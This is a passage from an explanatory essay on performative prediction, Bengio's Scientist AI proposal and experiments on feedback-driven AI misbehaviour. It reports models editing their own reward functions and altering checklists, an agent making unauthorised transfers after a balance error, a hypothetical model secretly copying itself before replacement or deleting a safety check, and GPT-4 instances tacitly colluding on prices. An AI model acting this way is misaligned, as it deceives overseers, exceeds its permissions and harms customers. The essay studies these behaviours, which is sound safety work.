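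Whether a predictor is pushed towards 0.98 depends on how people train it. If an engineer fits it to ten years of old records and never updates it, its published forecasts can't affect its score. They can if the newspaper measures accuracy after publication and uses the result to choose between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster always answers 0.10, another always answers 0.98, and each covers a hundred such banks. About 10 of the first forecaster's banks fail and about 98 of the second's, so the newspaper chooses the second, which has less than a third of the first's loss. Neither forecaster contains any model of depositors. A more capable predictor selected in the same way might work out which answer would score best for a bank it had never encountered.

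The AI researcher Abram Demski made this point in a story, "Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019). In it, people developing a machine that learns from feedback on its predictions come to realise that the feedback also rewards self-fulfilling prophecies, although nobody gave the machine any aim beyond accuracy.

### Where retraining settles

Many organisations retrain a model on the outcomes that followed their use of the previous version. Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose a central bank's inflation forecast influences wage demands, so that a forecast of θ per cent leads to average inflation of 1 + 0.5θ per cent. A forecast of 6 leads to inflation of 4. The bank then forecasts 4, which leads to 3, and the next forecasts are 3 and 2.5. The forecasts approach 2, the only forecast that equals the average inflation it leads to.

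In general, let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use the model. Each round of retraining chooses the model that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Risk is the expected loss. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

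ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far their distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The loss must be strongly convex and smooth. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the inflation example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. If wages overreacted and inflation were 1 + 1.2θ, a forecast of 6 would lead to 8.2 and then 10.84, and the forecasts would grow without limit.

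*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee fails if any of the three assumptions does. The newspaper's bank violates one of them, because its depositors' behaviour jumps at a forecast of one half and no finite ε can bound a jump. Retraining settles on 0.10 if the first forecast is 0.3 and on 0.98 if it is 0.6. The shop's forecaster is a borderline case. For forecasts below the level of demand, ε equals γ/β, so retraining reproduces any forecast in that range.

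*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even a unique stable point can have the highest risk of all the available models when risk includes the model's effect on the data. In the paper's example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges.

A bus company could fall into this trap. It chooses a level of service θ between 0 and 1, and the number of passengers, z, is 0.8θ because people give up on infrequent buses. Its profit is zθ − θ²/2. Full service attracts 0.8 units of passengers and earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A planning program that takes the number of passengers as fixed at 0.8 will calculate that cutting service to 0.8 is better. After that cut, passengers fall to 0.64 and profit to 0.192. The next cut, to 0.64, reduces profit to about 0.123, and the company ends up running no buses. The convergence condition holds because ε, at 0.8,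 is less than γ/β, at 1.

The alternative is to look for the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest risk when its own effects are taken into account. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable points and optima lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, but that finding an optimum directly is generally harder. The optimum is full service for the bus company and the forecast of 0.98 for the newspaper's bank. A program that searches for the optimum chooses its outputs for their effects, so it passes the causal test for agency even though people asked only for accuracy.

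The forecast that minimizes expected loss can also be dishonest. Suppose another bank fails with probability 0.25 if the forecast is below 0.30, while a forecast of 0.30 or more prompts a government rescue that cuts the probability to 0.01. The honest forecast, 0.25, has an expected loss of 0.562. A forecast of 0.30 is far too high, because it triggers the rescue, but its expected loss is only 0.365. The false forecast helps the bank in this case, but an accuracy measure that rewards false forecasts is a poor way to keep a predictor honest.

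### Scoring only unread answers

Stuart Armstrong, who had examined oracle AI with Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012, developed a remedy in 2017 that he called the *counterfactual oracle*. Before anyone can read the oracle's answer, a random device erases it with a small probability, say 1 per cent. The trainers score the answer only if the device erased it. If the bank fails with probability p when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle's expected loss is

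0.01 × [−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is lowest when q equals p. Readers' reactions don't appear in the formula, so the oracle gains nothing by causing a panic. If an unread forecast leaves the depositors calm, the best answer is 0.10.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose a bank would fail with probability 0.60 if nobody issued a warning, but the government would respond to a forecast of 0.60 with a rescue that cut the probability to 0.05. The forecast is useful to the government, but it is wrong for a depositor deciding whether to move her savings today, because the bank's probability of failure would then be 0.05.

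Training is also slow. If the trainers erase 1 per cent of answers, they need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions get no answer. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but make the oracle less useful, and officials facing an epidemic would be reluctant to erase any forecast. The method works best for questions that events will settle even if the answer is erased, such as whether a bank fails. If a bridge design is erased, nobody builds the bridge, so the trainers can't find out whether it would have stood.

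The trainers also have to keep the questions separate. Suppose the newspaper publishes Monday's forecast, which starts a run on the bank, and the device erases Tuesday's forecast about the same bank. If training rewards a low total loss over the week, Monday's alarming forecast lowers the total by making Tuesday's question easier. Scoring each answer only on its own question removes that reward, but the trainers must also avoid choosing between versions of the oracle by their total loss.

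### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he described it as a pure knowledge machine, with no self or goals, that would give probabilities instead of definite answers and monitor other AI systems.

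Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They propose building a very intelligent system while limiting its goals and its means to act. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a program trained only to estimate how often each class occurs has no goal, but it acquires a preference if someone arbitrarily gives one class double weight. A language model that only predicts text also has no goal until someone gives it one.

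In this design, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator estimates how probable they are. The design tolerates misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator because the estimator's neutrality is supposed to protect the user. Drexler's open agency model similarly separates proposers from critics, but LawZero also tries to control how the critic learns to judge.

Fornasiere and colleagues build on the earlier work on oracles to handle performative predictions. The trainers only ask how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, never simply whether it will fail. A correct estimator reports 0.10 for the first and 0.98 for the other two. It has no reason to prefer either result, because it doesn't choose which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. One difficulty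 is that no historical record shows the same bank in the same week under two different forecasts.

Someone or something still has to choose between 0.10 and 0.98. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that telling an oracle to choose the prediction that is better for humanity would bring back the problem of specifying good goals, which oracles were meant to avoid. It proposes instead an oracle that predicts as if its answer had no effect on the rest of the world. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among self-consistent predictions without regard to their consequences, such as by taking the one that expresses the most uncertainty about the future.

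That rule would save the newspaper's bank, since 0.10 is less certain than 0.98, but it could ruin another. If a bank fails with probability 0.02 after a forecast below one half and 0.60 after any other, forecasts of 0.02 and 0.60 are both accurate. The rule would choose 0.60 because it is less certain, making failure thirty times as likely as it would be after a forecast of 0.02. A rule that ignores consequences prevents the system from steering towards a hidden goal, but it doesn't prevent harm.

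### What the 2026 paper proposes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper by a team led by Bengio, describes the design mathematically and argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero announced the paper in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

Bengio's team would first change the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text, including text by people who are lying or pursuing goals. The team would label direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and everything else as claims by someone. "The bank's deposits are safe" would become "the bank's chief executive said on 3 March that its deposits are safe". The predictor would then have to explain why the chief executive said this, and one of the unknowns in that explanation is whether the deposits are safe.

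Suppose 95 per cent of banks like this one are sound. In a given week, a sound bank has a 20 per cent chance of announcing that its deposits are safe, while a bank in trouble has an 80 per cent chance. After the announcement, the probability that the bank is sound is

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

The announcement lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.83. An imitator would learn from the same sentence to tell people that deposits are safe.

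This calculation is a small example of a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities obtained by updating starting beliefs on evidence. The training target is the posterior Pₙ given the whole recorded dataset. The predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x). The training objective J is zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every query. The posterior can model malicious people and assign probabilities to what they would do without having their goals. It can be wrong if the data or starting beliefs are misleading, so "honest" here means faithful to the evidence rather than always correct.

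The second step is *consequence-invariant training*, in which nobody rewards or selects a predictor for what its deployed outputs cause. This rules out the newspaper's contest, as well as training ten versions, releasing them all and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. Developers may train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. If they later observe what those answers caused, they may use the observations as data for a new training run, but not for the current one.

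The paper expresses the idea as a symmetry. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and that the starting beliefs treat as equally likely. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and a forecast that it will move right makes it more likely to do so. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable. A predictor that steered the marker to +10 would have to forecast "right" more often than not at both +5 and −5. But under the symmetry, a predictor biased to the right at +5 must be biased to the left at −5, which makes the marker more likely to move away from +10 when it is at −5. The symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0 from both sides, as Bengio's team points out, because that behaviour is itself symmetrical.

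Consequences re-enter at the third step, in code outside the predictor. The scaffold looks for a forecast that remains correct once published:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

"Do" means that the scaffold sets the published forecast to q instead of observing it. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and it may pick the one with the lowest predicted harm. This handles both banks that have two self-consistent forecasts, but somebody has to define harm.

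If no forecast qualifies, the scaffold can take the one that comes closest, but this can also go wrong. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.60 after any forecast below 0.50, while a forecast of 0.50 or more triggers a rescue that cuts the probability to 0.05. A forecast of 0.49 misses by 0.11 and one of 0.50 misses by 0.45, so the scaffold would choose 0.49 and the bank would not be rescued. The scaffold's criteria have to cover such cases too.

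A *guardrail* then decides whether to release the answer. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail uses the predictor to compare the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. If H is the failure of the newspaper's bank and silence leaves its probability at 0.10, publishing 0.98 raises the log-odds by about 6.1 and publishing 0.10 leaves them unchanged. Any threshold between those values blocks the first forecast and allows the second. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, which it isn't if the blocked answer would have warned a hospital about a faulty ventilator.

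### The bound

A randomly initialised network has no coherent goal, and neither does the posterior. The theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training passes through between them. It counts a predictor as *dangerous* if releasing its answers through the guardrail, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering. It then states that, at any point in training,

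probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in one band disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same upper limit.

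Suppose, for illustration, that there are two bands, and that one predictor in 200 million is dangerous in the first and one in 50 million in the second, so R_shell is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If training multiplies the dangerous share by at most 500, the bound is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵, or one training run in 100,000. If training could multiply it by 50 million, the bound would be 1, which offers no reassurance because no probability can exceed 1.

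The proof is sound but short, and Bengio's team acknowledges that the theorem is algebraic once the limit on C_bad is assumed. The safety claim depends almost entirely on the two factors being small, which the team argues for but does not prove.

### Are the two factors small?

The paper argues that R_shell is small because a single wrong answer will rarely cause a catastrophe. To help cause one, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in a pattern that kept one harmful plan going. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies to harm 100 users over 100 critical turns of conversation each. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

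The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is still misleading, because such mistakes could easily have a common cause. A predictor that had learned to classify flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 flattering replies for that reason, without any plan or hidden goal. If one predictor in a thousand had learned this, the dangerous share would be at least one in a thousand.

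An appendix allows for this possibility by replacing the two factors with a more detailed bound for each band, exp(K + M + L − S). S measures how rare the harmful pattern is within the band. L accounts for the number of harmful patterns, M for a starting distribution that favours them, and K for features of training that happen to single them out. With invented values of 20 for K, 5 for M, 10 for L and 60 for S, the bound is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion. If S were only 30, the exponent would be +5, and a bound above 1 on a probability rules nothing out. According to the appendix, S can shrink drastically if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. A systematic misunderstanding of flattery could be such an error.

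How much an error affects the loss depends partly on what the trainers ask. Suppose questions about harm receive one ten-thousandth of the weight in training. A predictor that is badly wrong on all of them, by 5 units of loss each, raises its average loss by only 0.0005. The paper therefore requires developers to give safety questions substantial weight. They can do this and check it, but they have to anticipate which questions will matter.

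The argument for C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Training could favour dangerous predictors only if they shared some feature that it rewards for other reasons. Critics of oracles have long suggested that planning is such a feature. They argue that it is useful for many kinds of prediction, so the best predictor may contain a planner, which might then pursue its own aims. Bengio's team replies that any such planner must either show up in the system's explanations or make a coordinated set of errors, which training would penalise. This argument is reasonable against a planner that constantly deceives people, but weaker against one that errs only on a few questions the trainers didn't ask.

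Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers can't estimate R_shell in the bands that matter by sampling random networks, because a random network almost never performs as well as a trained one. Even the probability of getting 1,000 yes-or-no answers all correct by tossing coins is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The paper instead proposes that researchers search adversarially for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that these predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't establish the claim by finding none.

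The wider safety case has other premises that the paper supports with informal arguments or leaves for developers to check.

| Premise | What would go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail for the whole deployment | Perfect training could still produce an unsafe system |
| Training approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask | The predictor could be confidently wrong in use |
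| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning inside the system | "This will cause no harm" could mean something else |
| Future events follow the causal laws that produced the past data | Evidence from the past would not support forecasts |
| Nobody has designed the data or starting beliefs to steer the result | The honest answer itself could serve someone's plan |

The first premise is hard to satisfy because small increases in risk can accumulate across answers. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 or more. Fifty answers that each raise them by 0.09 would all pass. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, enough to raise a 1 per cent probability of harm to about 48 per cent. Bengio's team recognises the problem and suggests giving the whole deployment a risk budget, but leaves the details to future work.

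The third premise concerns knowledge that the predictor represents but doesn't report. Getting an AI to disclose such knowledge is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The design addresses part of this problem by making the system explain its predictions in ordinary language and scoring whether the explanations support them. The paper acknowledges that beliefs with no verbal form could remain hidden, but argues that the theorem doesn't require a complete solution.

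It also remains unclear how the written rule for developers relates to the mathematical symmetry. The theorem covers only one training run on a fixed dataset. If LawZero trained a new predictor every year on data from a world that the previous one had influenced, the series could drift, as the inflation forecasts did, even if no single run rewarded consequences. A company that dropped unpopular versions would also be selecting for consequences, even if its training code did not reward them.

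### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover misuse. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the guarantee concerns an AI doing harm of its own accord, not bad people using it to do harm. Someone who controls the system could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he thinks his approach offers a way to prevent such accidents.

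The result also does not cover mistakes that are not part of a coordinated pattern. The posterior may give a wrong answer because the data are incomplete, and one wrong answer about a drug dose can kill a patient.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, such as a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Bengio told Wiblin that he intends to build agents in a similar way, with a safety goal alongside the user's goal, and expects similar mathematics to cover them. The July paper leaves that case to future work, so its result doesn't yet resolve the objection that customers will demand agents.

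Finally, the theorem does not cover interactions between several predictors. Suppose a burglar asks one company's predictor which lock on a building is faulty and another's when the guard is likely to be away. Each answer alone raises the risk of burglary only slightly, and neither predictor's guardrail has a record of the other predictor's answer. Even if each predictor satisfies the theorem separately, the theorem does not limit the combined effect of their answers.

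### Criticism and progress

Much of the criticism so far has been about practice. According to Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in use as on paper, and fear that it will arrive too late because leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. He also asked Bengio why AI companies weren't investing in the method if it could make their systems more capable. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has now been published, so what the companies do next will be somewhat better evidence of how promising they find the method.

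The July paper reports no trained predictor and no measurement of either factor. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and tests of each component would follow. In April, Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, still describes the system as under development.

Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, TRT World reported, so scale matters. In September 2026 LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments for staff and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A model on the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview.

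A cheaper experiment would be to further train an existing language model on the new data and objective. Bengio's team says this could provide evidence about whether the method improves safety and reasoning. The experiment wouldn't test the theorem's full safety case, because the language model would already have learned from ordinary text how people pursue their goals, and the theorem requires a predictor trained only on contextualised data.

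## Controlled experiments

In the previous section, a newspaper chose between forecasters by how accurate their forecasts were after publication, and ended up with the one whose forecasts caused bank runs. Researchers can simulate contests like this, deciding what to reward and repeating a run with one thing changed. Their experiments cover single models whose outputs affect their later inputs, the same models in different scaffolds, and groups of models that share a market or a task.

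### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs whose outputs change the data they receive later. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its readers' clicks, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be useful, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

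An incentive to drive readers away is *present* if driving them away would raise the recommender's score. It is *hidden* if the training method would not lead the recommender to drive them away, even with unlimited capacity and experience. An engineer who changes the training method can therefore expose the incentive by accident, without changing how the recommender is scored.

To test for this, Krueger and colleagues built two simple problems. In one, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But whenever its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but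 removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce its error in the current round, so it doesn't find this strategy, whose benefit comes a round later.

The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the program to maximise only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect.

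With ordinary training, the programs almost never exploited the hidden incentive in either problem. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. The measure of performance stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often sacrificed current performance for later gains. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and the outer loop then copies it.

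Cooperation may emerge because the outer loop judges learners over several rounds, which is long enough for cooperating to increase their reward. However, cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the reward for it, so selecting for current reward favours cooperators.

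They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that added up rewards over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. They also tried *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and updates it with experience. The Q-learning program had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards, yet in three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because its current and previous moves were correlated. Training a program to pursue only immediate rewards can therefore take more than giving future rewards no weight.

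Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner arrives next. Suppose one learner is a cooperator and the other a defector. If each stays in its own environment, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector −0.5, so selection keeps the cooperator. If they swap after every round, the cooperator always follows the defector and scores −1, while the defector follows the cooperator and scores 0.5. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost its original level in both problems, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

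It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with an outer loop that selected for accuracy. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The outer loop increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the chance to influence readers.

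Krueger and colleagues designed their simulated readers to change in response to recommendations, so the simulation doesn't measure how much real readers would change. It does show that how engineers choose between versions of a program can matter as much as the objective they write down. An auditor who examined only the recommender's objective would find the same one, accurate prediction, in both cases. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio's team proposes would rule out this kind of selection.

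### Language models that read their own results

The 2020 experiments used tiny programs that changed only when training changed their weights. A language model can adapt without training, because its scaffold can put the results of earlier attempts into its next prompt. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can produce *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model improves a measured objective over repeated rounds while causing harmful side effects. In the paper's main example, a model tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter reads its previous tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

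The paper identifies two ways this can happen. In *output refinement*, the model improves a piece of work, such as a tweet, using feedback on earlier versions. In *policy refinement*, it changes its general approach after something goes wrong. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives an insufficient-balance error and then makes unauthorised transfers.

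Output refinement can make a post harsher even if the model doesn't prefer harsh language. Suppose a model rewrites a post every day, making it one step harsher or one step milder with equal probability, and the scaffold keeps whichever of the old and new versions gets more engagement. If harsher rewrites win 60 per cent of these comparisons and milder ones win 40 per cent, the post becomes 0.1 steps harsher per day on average (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4), or about five steps harsher after 50 days. Checking the model's rewrites wouldn't reveal this bias, since about half would be harsher and half milder, because it comes from the readers and the rule for choosing between versions.

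A safety test in which the model writes only one post would miss this. Pan and colleagues recommend tests that include feedback. In a later summary, Pan suggests running more rounds, simulating several kinds of loop and adding unusual events such as errors. Pan also reports that larger models can make the problem worse and that more careful prompts don't eliminate it. A developer can tell the model not to be toxic, but would have to think of every other side effect that might increase engagement.

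*Honesty to Subterfuge* describes a related experiment with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. In earlier research, models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring rules went on to edit their own reward functions or alter checklists to look more successful. The GPT-4o models began to exploit scoring rules without that training, by repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within one session. When the researchers included this reflection in a method that trains a model on its better attempts, GPT-4o-mini became more likely to learn such tricks, including editing its own reward function, so training can add a habit that starts in one session to the model's weights.

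The measurements from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models were trained differently and may exploit feedback more or less often. The mechanism still matters, however. Pan writes that similar loops have since led to misaligned behaviour in production systems, including Grok and Codex. Those incidents had no control group, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

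### The same models in different scaffolds

Developers usually test a language model's safety by giving it questions directly, although many customers will use it inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much this matters for six leading models available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, flattery of the user's opinions, and refusal of the right requests. Each model answered them directly and through three scaffolds:

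- *ReAct*, in which the model can reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator;
- a *multi-agent* scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once;
- *map-reduce*, in which the model divides the question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent for ReAct, 75.0 per cent for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences below two percentage points as negligible, so only map-reduce had a meaningful effect on the average. It produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct answering did.

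Much of this drop may come from missing answer choices. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the model usually left out the choices when it divided a question into smaller ones. Suppose a nurse and a mechanic arrived late, the question is which of them forgot the keys, and the choices are "nurse", "mechanic" and "not enough information". If one part of the system is asked only who is more likely to forget keys, it may pick one of them. The final step receives the full question again, but it also receives that guess.

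Gringras tested this explanation by restoring the options to every part of the system. The table shows how many of 200 questions about bias and false beliefs each model answered safely.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
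| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 91 per cent of the loss for Opus, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. The added text also told the models to consider the options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of seeing the options.

This result complicates Drexler's advice to give each component only the information it needs, because someone or something has to determine what that is. In map-reduce, the model did this badly. It gave each part only its own small question and left out the option of answering that nobody could know.

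A critic with a narrow task can also make the system worse at answering plain questions, even when it does what its instructions require. On questions about bias, the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the passage didn't contain enough information to answer, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage did contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras varied the strength of the instruction to look for bias. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22 points for Mistral.

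The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. A scaffold that helps one model may harm another, so a company has to test the combination it intends to use.

The question format of a test also has to be chosen carefully. In a separate experiment, five of the models resisted flattery in 33.7 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 per cent of open-ended answers to the same questions. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The gap is much larger than the average effect of any of the scaffolds.

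Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6. The scaffolds were simple, with no web search or access to outside systems. Most importantly, the models only answered questions, so the experiment did not measure how they would act.

### Answers and actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this difference undermines many safety tests. A psychologist who uses a questionnaire to measure extraversion has to show that people with high scores act extraverted. Similarly, a test that asks models about hypothetical situations measures agents' safety only if the answers predict what the same models do in a scaffold, and only if that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

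The paper argues that the first of these assumptions will probably fail because an agent differs from a model answering a question in its inputs, possible actions, interactions with the environment and internal processing. Its example is a model that a company will soon replace. A questionnaire explains the situation in a few paragraphs, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerns its replacement and that it could copy itself, and it could act by running commands instead of choosing between yes and no.

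An agent could be safer or more dangerous than its answers suggest. A model that says it would copy itself might never notice the email. Another might say no because it recognizes the question as a test of character, then delete a safety check during a long programming task because the check keeps causing errors. The questionnaire also relies on a model accurately reporting what it would do, which it may not be able to do even if it has no reason to lie.

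Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. Gringras's results only partly support their argument. Gringras found that scores can change when a model answers through a scaffold, but ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold barely changed the average. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to give models the questionnaire, put the same models in realistic versions of the situations it describes, and compare the results. If the answers predicted the actions well, developers could keep using the questionnaire, which is much cheaper.

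### Prices that nobody agreed on

The experiments so far tested one model at a time, even when a scaffold used several copies of it. Simulated markets test how programs with separate owners affect each other. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms, and the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Economists doubted that this would matter much in practice, because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

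Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of rival firms in almost the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, each model set its firm's price, then received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The models could write notes to themselves for the next period but couldn't message each other. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a computer program.

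Each unit costs the firms 1. Under the demand formula, if both firms choose the most profitable price given what the other charges, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 22 per period. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge about 1.92, and each firm would earn about 34. Customers would pay 31 per cent more per unit and buy 23 per cent less.

A firm charging 1.92 could earn more in the short run by cutting its price to about 1.66. It would make about 41 in that period, and its competitor's profit would fall to about 20. But if the competitor responded with competitive prices from then on, both would earn about 22 per period. The first firm would make 7 more in one period and 12 less in every later period than if it had kept its price at 1.92. High prices can therefore last without an agreement, as long as each firm expects the other to retaliate.

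Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged the models to try risky strategies and stated that lower prices usually sell more. Prices in the last 50 periods exceeded the competitive level under both sets, but they were substantially higher under the first, sometimes even above the level a monopolist would choose. Total profits under the first set were close to the maximum. Although the first set didn't state that lower prices sell more, the models given it consistently said so when the researchers asked.

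High prices could mean that the models were avoiding a price war or that they had failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To investigate, Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans and found 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then returned to early points in the 42 runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and ran the market again. The models set substantially higher prices than before. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices, although it doesn't show how much of the original increase they caused.

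The models' choices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment. When one model cut its price, the other tended to lower its own for several periods, then gradually raise it again. The pattern was stronger under the instructions that produced higher prices.

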